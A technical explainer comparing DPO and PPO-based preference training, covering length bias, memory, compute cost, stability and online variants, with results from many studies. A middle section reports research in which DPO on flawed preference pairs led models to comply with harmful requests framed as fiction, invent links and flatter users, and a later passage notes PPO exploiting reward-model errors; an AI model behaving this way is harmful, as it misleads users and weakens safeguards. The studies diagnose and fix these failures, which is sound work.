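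The best settings were broadly the same across chat benchmarks, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. Benchmarks with fixed answers showed almost no such agreement, because settings that helped one ability often did not help another. It makes sense to choose settings using several chat benchmarks and use the fixed-answer ones to catch regressions. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between settings may be noise.

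Once the win rate has clearly passed its peak, the immediate remedy is to go back to the best checkpoint. The next run can use a lower learning rate, a higher β or fewer steps.

### Responses keep getting longer, or become too short

Length normalisation doesn't remove a judge's bias towards longer responses, because the bias is in the labels. If two responses of 400 and 100 tokens are equally good, but the judge's reward rises by 0.001 points per token, the longer one scores 0.3 points more and wins 57% of comparisons. Plain and normalised DPO both minimise their loss at a margin of 0.3 in favour of the longer response. With the normalised loss at β = 5, this means the longer response's average log-ratio ends up 0.06 nats per token higher than the shorter one's.

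A large change in response length may barely change the log-ratios. If the reference model has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping after each token, its responses average 200 tokens. If training lowers that chance to 1 in 300, the average rises to 300 tokens, but the log-probability of each token before the end rises by only 0.0017 nats. Length therefore needs to be measured on newly sampled responses, along with the share that reach the generation limit. If many responses never end, the first things to check are whether the loss mask includes the end token and whether the training responses were truncated.

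A trial run on a small model may overstate how much longer a larger model's responses will become. In the Pythia experiments, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1B model than for the two larger models.

Responses usually become too short because the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones, the judge favours brevity, or an explicit length penalty is too strong. Average length can hide this if simple questions get longer answers and difficult ones get shorter answers, so it helps to record length separately for each type of prompt.

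AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the judge would prefer a model's responses if they were as long as the baseline's. Comparing it with the raw win rate shows how much of a gain depends on length. In the Apple paper's main comparison, OLMo's raw win rate was 8.1% with plain DPO and 11.8% with the penalised, normalised loss. The length-controlled rates were 9.0% and 9.9%, so correcting for length removed about three quarters of the gain.

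The correction adjusts the judge's verdicts but doesn't change what the model writes, so a model that writes twice as much as its users want can still have a high length-controlled win rate. The regression also cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove credit for a thorough answer. If nearly all of a model's responses are much longer or shorter than the baseline's, the estimate depends on extrapolation. A length-controlled gain is most convincing when the raw win rate holds steady and the average length suits the task.

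The most direct remedy is to rebalance the data by length. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs, dropping a third of those pairs makes longer and shorter chosen responses equally common. This may discard some genuine preferences for detail. R-DPO keeps all the pairs and penalises each token instead, but the penalty needs tuning.

### The model learns an unwanted behaviour from the pairs

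Some failures occur because training works as intended on bad labels. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced several to individual examples in Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes the method and experiments. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote in a September 2026 account that the open release of its data and checkpoints made the work possible.

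Before preference training begins, the method predicts what a dataset will teach the model. It runs the SFT model on every chosen and rejected response and identifies the concepts present with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features. It then groups similar pairs and looks for concepts that are unusually common in a group's chosen responses, which DPO should strengthen, or in its rejected responses, which DPO should weaken.

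The predictions were tested by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and comparing its responses with the SFT model's. They explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed, while narrower predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures may not hold for other prompts.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO weakened a model's safeguards, as predicted. In some preference pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request framed as fiction, while the rejected response refused. The model also picked up habits that a standard evaluation would probably miss. After DPO, it gave more links in response to sensitive questions, and almost all of them were invented. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, because a cluster of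 pairs had rewarded it.

Dataset averages can hide such clusters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies 9,895 pairs in Dolci in which exactly one response agrees with the user's stated view. The agreeing response was chosen in 34% of these pairs, and in only 11% of those where the user's view was false. On average, the labels therefore discourage flattery, and Goodfire found that DPO left general sycophancy roughly unchanged. But the model started praising users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

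Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of fix:

- Data filtering removes the pairs or tokens that teach the behaviour.
- Reward shaping adjusts the margin according to how strongly each response shows it.
- Activation steering adds the behaviour to the model's internal activity during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training, then removes it afterwards.

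Reward shaping works much like R-DPO's length term. Suppose a detector scores compliance with a harmful request as 1 and refusal as 0, and the loss adds twice the difference between the chosen and rejected scores to the margin. A pair whose chosen response complies and whose rejected response refuses then starts at a margin of +2, with an error term of 0.12 instead of 0.5, so it has less than a quarter of its usual influence. A pair with the opposite preference starts at −2, with an error term of 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore train the model to refuse more strongly than the labels alone would, whereas filtering can only remove a pair's influence.

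Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent fix for the weakened safeguards. It made the models refuse more harmful requests without a similar rise in refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's accuracy gain. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit in this test. Activation steering worked poorly until the researchers applied it to the rejected responses.

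The fixes worked less well when the behaviour was closely related to others. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, often reduced tables and emojis too. Of the four narrow behaviours the researchers tried to remove, only invented links showed a statistically reliable decline, and they were still more common than in the SFT model. The strange fan fiction persisted after filtering, possibly because the SFT data contained an even larger cluster of it. A developer may need to correct the SFT data as well.

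Goodfire's earlier experiment, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, gives clearer figures for fixing the data. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that its SFT version had refused, but only when the prompt included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing. They ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this pattern.

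Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, with no loss in mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Removing all the data from four of the 20 models that generated the responses cut harmful responses by 84%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for a language-model judge. These results come from 120 test prompts and one kind of harmful behaviour, but they show that checking pairs by source model is a sensible first step.

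### What to log, and when to stop

The limits below are rules of thumb for a run with about ten evaluations. They assume 400 prompts for measuring refusals and 800 for win rates. At those sizes, a difference of two standard errors is roughly 6 percentage points for refusals and 5 for win rates.

| What to log | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Loss and margins before the first update | The loss is not 0.69, or the margins are not zero |
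| Length-normalised margin and accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy is still near 50% after a fifth of the run |
| Average and lowest token log-ratios of chosen responses | No fixed limit; if they keep falling, check refusals and read new responses |
| Chat win rate, raw and length-controlled | Both are more than 5 points below their best at two evaluations in a row |
| KL divergence, per response and per token | It keeps rising after the win rate has stopped improving |
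| Length of new responses, and share reaching the limit | Length changes by more than 25% with no gain in win rate, or many more responses fail to end |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Harmful-request refusals fall, or harmless-request refusals rise, by more than 6 points |
| Mathematics, code or other checkable tests | A score that matters falls by more than two standard errors |
| Fifty new responses, read by a person | A new habit appears repeatedly, such as invented links, flattery or strings of punctuation |

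## The PPO-based alternative: its steps, memory and training time

PPO-based RLHF can start from the same SFT model and preference pairs as length-normalised DPO, but a developer has to keep more models in memory and generate text throughout the run.

### One round of training

The first stage fits the reward model to the pairs, using the loss given earlier, and then freezes it. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. Rescaling changes the effect of β, since halving every score changes the optimal policy in the same way as doubling β. The values of β in PPO and plain DPO are therefore comparable only if the scores keep their Bradley-Terry scale.

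PPO then repeats a cycle. First, the current policy generates a response, called a rollout in reinforcement learning, to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 from customers at this stage.

The reward model reads each finished response and outputs one score. Lambert and colleagues take the score at the end token, and they give a response −10 if it reaches the length limit without one. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies at every token:

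reward of token t = −β × log[π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)], plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out. Over a response, these rewards add up to the score minus β times the log-ratio, as in the objective that RLHF shares with DPO.

A score for the whole response doesn't show which tokens earned it. PPO estimates this with a value model, a second trained network that predicts, before each token, the total reward still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things turned out than the value model had predicted. With V(t) for the prediction before token t, and zero after the last token, the usual estimate is:

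δₜ = reward of token t + V(t+1) − V(t)

Aₜ = δₜ + λ × δₜ₊₁ + λ² × δₜ₊₂ + …

Lambert and colleagues set λ to 0.95. The table works through a three-token response with a score of 1 and β = 0.1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| KL part of the reward | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Reward model's score | | | 1.00 |
| Value before the token | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
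| δ | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

At λ = 1, the first token's advantage would be 0.37, the total reward of 0.87 minus the prediction of 0.50. That estimate is noisy because it depends on how one response ended. At λ = 0, the advantage would be 0.05 and depend entirely on the value model's next prediction. In a long response, the estimate relies heavily on the value model even at λ = 0.95, because a δ 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.006, so the final score influences early tokens mainly through the predictions in between.

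The value model trains alongside the policy, minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Ouyang's and Lambert's teams initialised it with the reward model's weights. In Lambert's later experiments on school mathematics, this worked better than initialising it from the DPO model.

The last step updates the policy. Let ρₜ be the probability of a token under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under π_old, the version that wrote the response. PPO maximises:

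average over tokens of min(ρₜ × Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At ε = 0.2, if a token has an old probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.24 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.16 brings no further gain. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the gradient nonzero when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, so training can still correct it. Clipping restricts change only within one round, because π_old is updated with each new batch. The reference model stays fixed for the whole run and limits how far the policy can move in total.

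Clipping matters only if the program updates the policy more than once on the same batch, because ρₜ is 1 at the first update. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Lambert and colleagues made one in the runs they compared with DPO, so clipping should have had no effect there. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would make the two probabilities in ρₜ differ even when the weights are identical.

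After the update, the program discards the responses and samples new ones. Lambert's settings use 300,000 responses in batches of 224, or about 1,340 rounds. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, because PPO alone had made the model worse on some public benchmarks. The term greatly reduced these declines without lowering the labellers' ratings.

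### A KL penalty that can respond

PPO samples new responses in every round and computes their log-ratios as part of the reward, so it measures the policy's KL divergence from the reference model during training.

Ziegler and colleagues used the measurement to control β. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

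error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 8 nats and a measured divergence of 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At a measured divergence of 12 nats, the error would be 0.5, but clipping limits it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 rounds, so the controller corrects a steady drift but responds little to noise in a single batch.

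DPO has a fixed β and no such measurement. Raising β halfway through a DPO run would enlarge every margin and so weaken the updates on pairs that already have a large positive margin, but without opposing labels, nothing would move their log-ratios back towards zero. In PPO, by contrast, a higher β immediately lowers the reward of tokens that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

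Recent reinforcement learning often drops the KL penalty altogether. *Olmo 3* removes it to allow larger changes to the policy, and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, also describes training without KL regularisation. Most of Olmo 3's rewards come from programs that check an answer, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Olmo 3's result is therefore weak evidence for removing the penalty when a reward model supplies the score.

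### Memory for an 8B model

Training with AdamW at mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the totals in gigabytes are:

| | Policy | Value model | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
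|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 128 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 288 |
| DPO | 128 | – | 16 | – | 144 |
| DPO, cached reference | 128 | – | – | – | 128 |

PPO needs at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs for these models, and either form of DPO needs at least two. The value model accounts for most of the difference because it is the only extra network being trained.

The table leaves out the memory used for generation and for activations, which are the intermediate results that training keeps until it computes the gradient. While a model generates text, it stores a cache entry for every token so far. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the smallest Tülu 3 model, each entry takes about 131 kilobytes. Lambert's PPO runs limit prompts to 2,048 tokens and responses to 1,024, so generating all 224 responses at once would take up to 90 gigabytes of cache. Systems that generate on separate GPUs also need another copy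 of the policy there, at 16 gigabytes per copy. DPO never generates during training, so it needs neither the cache nor the extra copy.

PPO doesn't have to take twice as much memory as DPO, because the reward and value models can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for their policy with 175 billion. This saved compute, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. At the same number of bytes per parameter, their setup takes about 3,260 gigabytes, compared with 3,150 for DPO and 6,300 for PPO with four equally large models.

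### Tülu 3's controlled comparison

Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO twice. In the first test, the UltraFeedback comparison described earlier, PPO scored about the same as plain DPO and below the best length-normalised run. Later in development, they ran a more careful comparison, training a reward model on one of their own preference mixes and then running PPO on the same prompts DPO had used. The DPO run here presumably used the length-normalised form, as the team's data experiments did.

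The researchers trained the reward model once and did not try to improve it. For PPO, they varied the KL coefficient between 0.01 and 0.05 and trained with and without learning-rate warm-up. PPO's average scores were slightly below DPO's. PPO received little tuning, however, and the researchers add that more tuning or computing power could well raise its scores.

The difference in training time was much larger. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes, and DPO took about 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per node, PPO used about 448 GPU-hours and DPO about 32, so PPO used 14 times as many. If the PPO runs used the full 300,000 responses, they generated and trained on about three responses per second.

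This ratio leaves out the time spent generating and judging the preference pairs. Both methods used the pairs, DPO directly and PPO through the reward model, so including that time lowers the ratio. If the pairs had taken 20 node-hours, the totals would have been 76 and 24, a ratio of about 3. At the $2 per H100-hour that *Olmo 3* uses for its estimates, the two runs differ by about $830. Geng and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4o ratings for the final Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000, so for a team that pays for judgements, the choice of algorithm may barely change the total cost of a single run.

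The comparison also omits factors that favour DPO. The 28 hours appear to cover only the PPO run, not reward-model training. Developers also rarely stop at one run. Eight PPO runs at this size take 448 node-hours and eight DPO runs take 32, while the cost of the pairs stays the same. Lambert and colleagues gave the expense of repeated experiments as a reason for doing most of their preference tuning with DPO.

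However, a trained reward model can score responses to new prompts without new preference pairs, and several policies can share it. The ratio also reflects one team's software and settings in 2024, and later methods have changed both.

### Training without a value model

Two widely used methods remove the value model. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) both sample several responses to each prompt and use the group's own rewards as the standard of comparison. For response i, with reward rᵢ, the advantages are:

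RLOO: rᵢ − average reward of the other responses

GRPO: (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the reward model scores four responses to a prompt 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, their RLOO advantages are 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67, and their GRPO advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Within one prompt, the two sets of advantages differ only by a constant factor.

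The difference matters more across prompts. When the responses in a group are nearly equal, GRPO's division still gives them advantages as large as those in a group with clear winners and losers, which could amplify noise in a reward model's scores. Olmo 3 leaves out the division because it gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions.

For an 8B model, removing the value model cuts total memory from 288 to 160 gigabytes. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, training doesn't need the reward or reference models either, and the total falls to 128 gigabytes, the same as DPO with a cached reference. Without the value model, credit assignment is less precise because every token in a response gets the same advantage. With eight responses per prompt, a batch of 224 responses also covers 28 prompts instead of 224.

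GRPO originally averaged the objective over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. If two bad responses of 100 and 400 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token in the short one gets a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one −0.0025, so training discourages the long response less per token. Olmo 3 instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. If the batch contained only these two responses, every token would get −0.002.

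They thus removed from reinforcement learning a division by response length much like the one that normalised DPO adds. The two choices are compatible because the division in DPO changes the margin, and with it which response the policy appears to favour, whereas in GRPO the reward has already determined which response to favour and the division changes only how strongly the update affects each token's probability.

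### Faster generation

Training is fast because all the tokens of a response are already known, so the GPU can process them in parallel, whereas generation has to produce them one after another. Generating many responses at once greatly increases the total number of tokens produced per second. *TAILROLL* (2026), a paper on speeding up this stage, found that each response in a batch of 256 was generated half as fast as it was alone, so the batch produced 128 times as many tokens per second as a single response.

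Responses finish at different times, and a simple system waits for the longest before starting the next batch. *Olmo 3* calculates the possible waste as the maximum length minus the average, divided by the maximum. This is 54% for its reasoning models, whose responses averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000. Chat responses that average 300 tokens under a limit of 1,024 could waste up to 71%. Continuous batching avoids this waste by starting a new response as soon as one ends.

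Asynchronous training removes another wait by having one group of GPUs generate responses while another updates the policy. Some systems also replace the generating model's weights mid-response, so successive versions of the policy write different parts of it. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes both continuous batching and these in-flight updates as critical for training on long responses.

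Olmo 3's developers measured each change in turn, with one node of eight A100 GPUs generating and a second node training.

| System | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2's original system | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better threading as well | 1,358 |
| With in-flight updates as well | 2,949 |

The final system was 3.3 times as fast as the first, and in-flight updates contributed most to the speedup. When the team repeated the 7B reasoning model's training with the improved system, the model reached similar performance in 6 days instead of about 15.

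The drawback is that the policy learns from responses generated by older versions of itself. The ratio ρₜ then starts away from 1, and the clip has an effect even with a single update per batch. Developers also limit how old those versions can be. *K2-Horizon* drops any response containing a token from a policy more than five updates old. *TAILROLL* points out that uneven work among the generating GPUs remains a problem, because asynchronous training keeps the resulting delay from holding up the trainer but doesn't remove it.

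### What online training costs in 2025 and 2026

Even with these improvements, generation takes most of the time. In one of Olmo 3's main runs, each step took about 1,000 seconds, but the update itself took only 125. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for each stage of the final runs. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models reason at length first.

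| Olmo 3 model | DPO | RL, updating the policy | RL, generating | RL total relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 times |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 times |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 times |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 times |

Reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model took the equivalent of about 18 days on 28 nodes. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $192,000, compared with $1,300 for DPO. For the 32B Instruct model, reinforcement learning cost about $11,400 and DPO about $1,550. Reinforcement learning cost more for Think than for Instruct mostly because the policy updates processed more text, about 18.7 billion tokens compared with 564 million.

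These ratios don't show how much more compute PPO would need than DPO, because Olmo 3 used a method based on GRPO, with rewards from checking programs and a language-model judge, and ran it after DPO on different prompts. The Instruct figures are the better guide for ordinary chat because the responses are short. They suggest that online training still takes roughly ten times as much compute as DPO, even without a value model and with much faster generation. The DPO figures also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. The team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on other, less powerful hardware to generate data for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning, but Morrison and colleagues do not break that total down by stage.

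Across all four models, the final reinforcement-learning runs took 59 times as many GPU-hours as the final DPO runs. With development included, reinforcement learning took about 1.41 million GPU-hours and DPO about 67,000, a ratio of 21. The gap is smaller because the team used some of the time DPO saved to test more candidates. They ran 34 hours of trials for every hour of final DPO training, compared with 11 for reinforcement learning.

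A small team can nevertheless do online training. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples by their cost, trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on a single machine with eight H100s. Each run with the 8B model took around five days, or 960 GPU-hours, and a run with the 4B model took around two days. The paper measured progress on competition mathematics, where responses are usually much longer than in chat.

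At the other extreme, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an asynchronous campaign by the company Reflection on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. It produced more than 100 million responses in four weeks, mostly to train coding, reasoning and tool use. If all the GPUs were busy throughout, the campaign used about 7 million GPU-hours, or roughly four GPU-minutes per response.

GPU-hours also don't measure engineering work. Continuous batching made Olmo 3's system slower than the simple method until the team added a thread to keep the generation queue full. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, writes that open-source reinforcement-learning software is still less mature than what the leading laboratories use, and that little high-quality training data is public. Feuer's team started from existing open-source frameworks but still had to develop its own system.

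## Stability and results: which method to use when

DPO has a reputation for being more stable than PPO. Stability can mean that a run doesn't diverge (the model doesn't suddenly start to write nonsense), that results vary little with settings such as β and the learning rate, or that gains persist when training continues. PPO has more components that can make a run diverge. The evidence that the two methods differ in the other two senses is much weaker.

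### What makes PPO unstable

PPO uses the value model's predictions to assign credit to tokens, so errors in those predictions can push training in the wrong direction. In the three-token example in the previous section, the value model predicted a total reward of 0.50 before the first token, which gave that token an advantage of 0.35. If it had predicted 1.00, the advantage would have been −0.15, and PPO would have made the token less probable even though the response was good.

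Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, met this problem when they tried to speed up training. Their original system sampled responses to 64 prompts before making one update, while the faster one sampled responses to 512 prompts before making eight. By the later updates, the stored log-probabilities and value predictions came from outdated models, and the value model learned too slowly to give reliable advantages. Training was severely unstable until they recomputed the log-probabilities and value predictions before every update. Training time then fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average benchmark score slipped from 61.7 to 61.1. The fix sets the ratio ρₜ to 1 at every update, so the objective no longer corrects for responses sampled from an older policy.

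Advantages are also noisy, especially when success is rare. If a policy solves programming problems 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 responses contain no correct program, compared with 0.6% of batches of 512. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) added three precautions one at a time while training CodeLlama 34B on programming problems. The table shows the share of test problems solved with five attempts.

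| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving-average reference as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a correct program gets a reward of 10, a wrong one gets 0, and one program in ten is correct. If the value model predicts the average reward of 1, the advantages are +9 and −1, which normalisation turns into +3 and −0.33. The size of the updates therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

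The last precaution replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights. If each update keeps 99% of the old average, the SFT model's share of the average halves every 69 updates. This suits hard programming problems, where staying close to the SFT model limits how much the policy can improve, but it removes the fixed reference's limit on how far the policy can drift in total. On dialogue, the three precautions together raised a reward model's average score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so they matter most when the task is difficult.

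Even with accurate advantages, PPO can exploit errors in the reward model. When Ivison and colleagues continued their best run for three epochs, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after half an epoch and its school mathematics score after one. Lowering the KL coefficient similarly improved AlpacaEval results but made mathematics worse, probably because GPT-4 had labelled the reward model's training data and also judged AlpacaEval. A low coefficient did less harm with a 70-billion-parameter reward model than with a 13-billion-parameter one.

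Changing the prompts can also worsen PPO's results. Adding mathematics and coding prompts barely affected Ivison's 13B Llama 2 model, whose average score fell from 62.8 to 62.4. The same change cut a Llama 3 8B model's average from 65.8 to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The researchers used one epoch and one update per batch for their main runs because extra passes over the same responses destabilised training and longer runs occasionally collapsed.

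### DPO can diverge too

DPO training can fail suddenly, even though it has no value model and, in its offline form, no generation loop to go wrong. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain DPO runs often diverged, and that raising epsilon (ε), a small constant in the Adam optimiser, reduced the problem.

Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent size plus ε. For a steady gradient g, the step is roughly:

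learning rate × g / (|g| + ε)

A gradient of 10⁻⁶ produces 99% of a full step when ε is 10⁻⁸, but only 9% when ε is 10⁻⁵. A gradient of 10⁻³ still produces 99% at the larger ε. A larger ε therefore keeps updates small when the gradient is small, which restores some of the protection that the flattening sigmoid should provide. It also slows training, but a higher learning rate can compensate. β multiplies the gradient in both forms of DPO, so a value of ε that works at one β may not work at another.

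DPO's sensitivity to β and the learning rate is at least as important in practice. Ivison and colleagues tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. They chose a β of 0.01, equivalent to a normalised β of 3 for 300-token responses, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Mahadik's experiments showed that a poor combination can leave the model worse than it was after SFT. Length normalisation seemed to reduce this sensitivity in Ahrabian's search, though the narrower range of β may explain part of the difference.

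No number of epochs is best in every case. Ivison's DPO runs worked well with three epochs, but some of the summarisation runs described earlier peaked after a quarter of an epoch. PPO offers no clear advantage here, since Ivison's PPO runs passed their peak on some benchmarks within one epoch.

### Early comparisons of plain DPO and PPO

The studies in this part all used plain DPO. The main comparison of PPO with length-normalised DPO is Tülu 3's test, in which PPO scored slightly lower with limited tuning.

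The results in the original DPO paper favoured DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was about 61%, and PPO's was 57%. Both tasks have short responses, and the PPO runs lacked some of the precautions that Xu and colleagues later tested.

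Xu's comparisons strongly favoured PPO. In one, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, labelling the more helpful response as better if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to a model released with the dataset.

| | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
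| The same, dropping pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, dropping pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO depended heavily on its data. Further SFT helped because it brought the policy closer to the responses in the dataset, as the coverage argument predicts. Dropping the pairs with two safe responses made the model safer but less helpful, as expected, since those were the only pairs where the preference was based on helpfulness. PPO was safe and helpful without filtering.

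For iterated DPO, the researchers sampled new responses from the latest policy, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again. On Anthropic's dialogue data, plain DPO scored an average of 0.611 on an independent reward model, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iteration closed about 63% of the gap between plain DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons with plain DPO and lost 30%, with the rest ties. Against iterated DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%.

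On programming tasks, iterated DPO made every model worse. It lowered the share of introductory problems that CodeLlama 34B solved from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. On CodeContests, a harder set, the plain DPO model solved no problems and often wrote meaningless code, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and the PPO model solved 22.4%.

These are serious failures, but they don't show that a model cannot learn to program through DPO. Olmo 3's DPO stage, for instance, raised its score on LiveCodeBench. Xu's PPO runs on code also used test results instead of a learned reward model, so they provide little evidence about classic RLHF. PPO did not always do best, although the abstract suggests it did. With the 7B model, it solved 29.4% of introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for SFT alone.

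Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they trained a 13B Tülu 2 model with both methods on five datasets. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill.

| Preference data | Plain DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

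PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, as DPO's scores varied by 6.3 points across datasets. PPO's average gain of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO damaged safety more than PPO did. PPO was also 2.9 points better at coding but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

Using a 70B reward model instead of a 13B one improved results after PPO training by only 0.6 points, mostly from mathematics. The difference was larger when the reward models chose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, where the 70B model improved results by 10.3 points and the 13B model by 5.8. PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1 with an 8B reward model, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

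### Giving DPO fresh responses

PPO differs from offline DPO in its loss and in where its responses come from. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these differences by keeping the DPO loss and varying how often they refreshed the model that generates responses. Training is fully online if this model is refreshed after every update, semi-online if it is refreshed after several updates, and ordinary offline DPO on the starting model's own responses if it is never refreshed.

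The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat prompts, where an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. For each chat prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The online baseline was GRPO instead of PPO, and none of the DPO runs used length normalisation. GPT-4 was the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

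| | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

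Most of the benefit came from using fresh responses rather than replacing the DPO loss. On mathematics, the semi-online and online methods were too close to rank. On chat, online DPO beat GRPO on one benchmark and lost on the other. A refresh interval of 100 updates worked for mathematics but was too unstable for chat, where 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts. The study used one starting model, so the best interval may differ for other models.

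Semi-online training is attractive because the same frozen version of the model can generate all the responses for an interval, so many GPUs can work in parallel without waiting for the trainer. DPO's training step also needs only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger groups.

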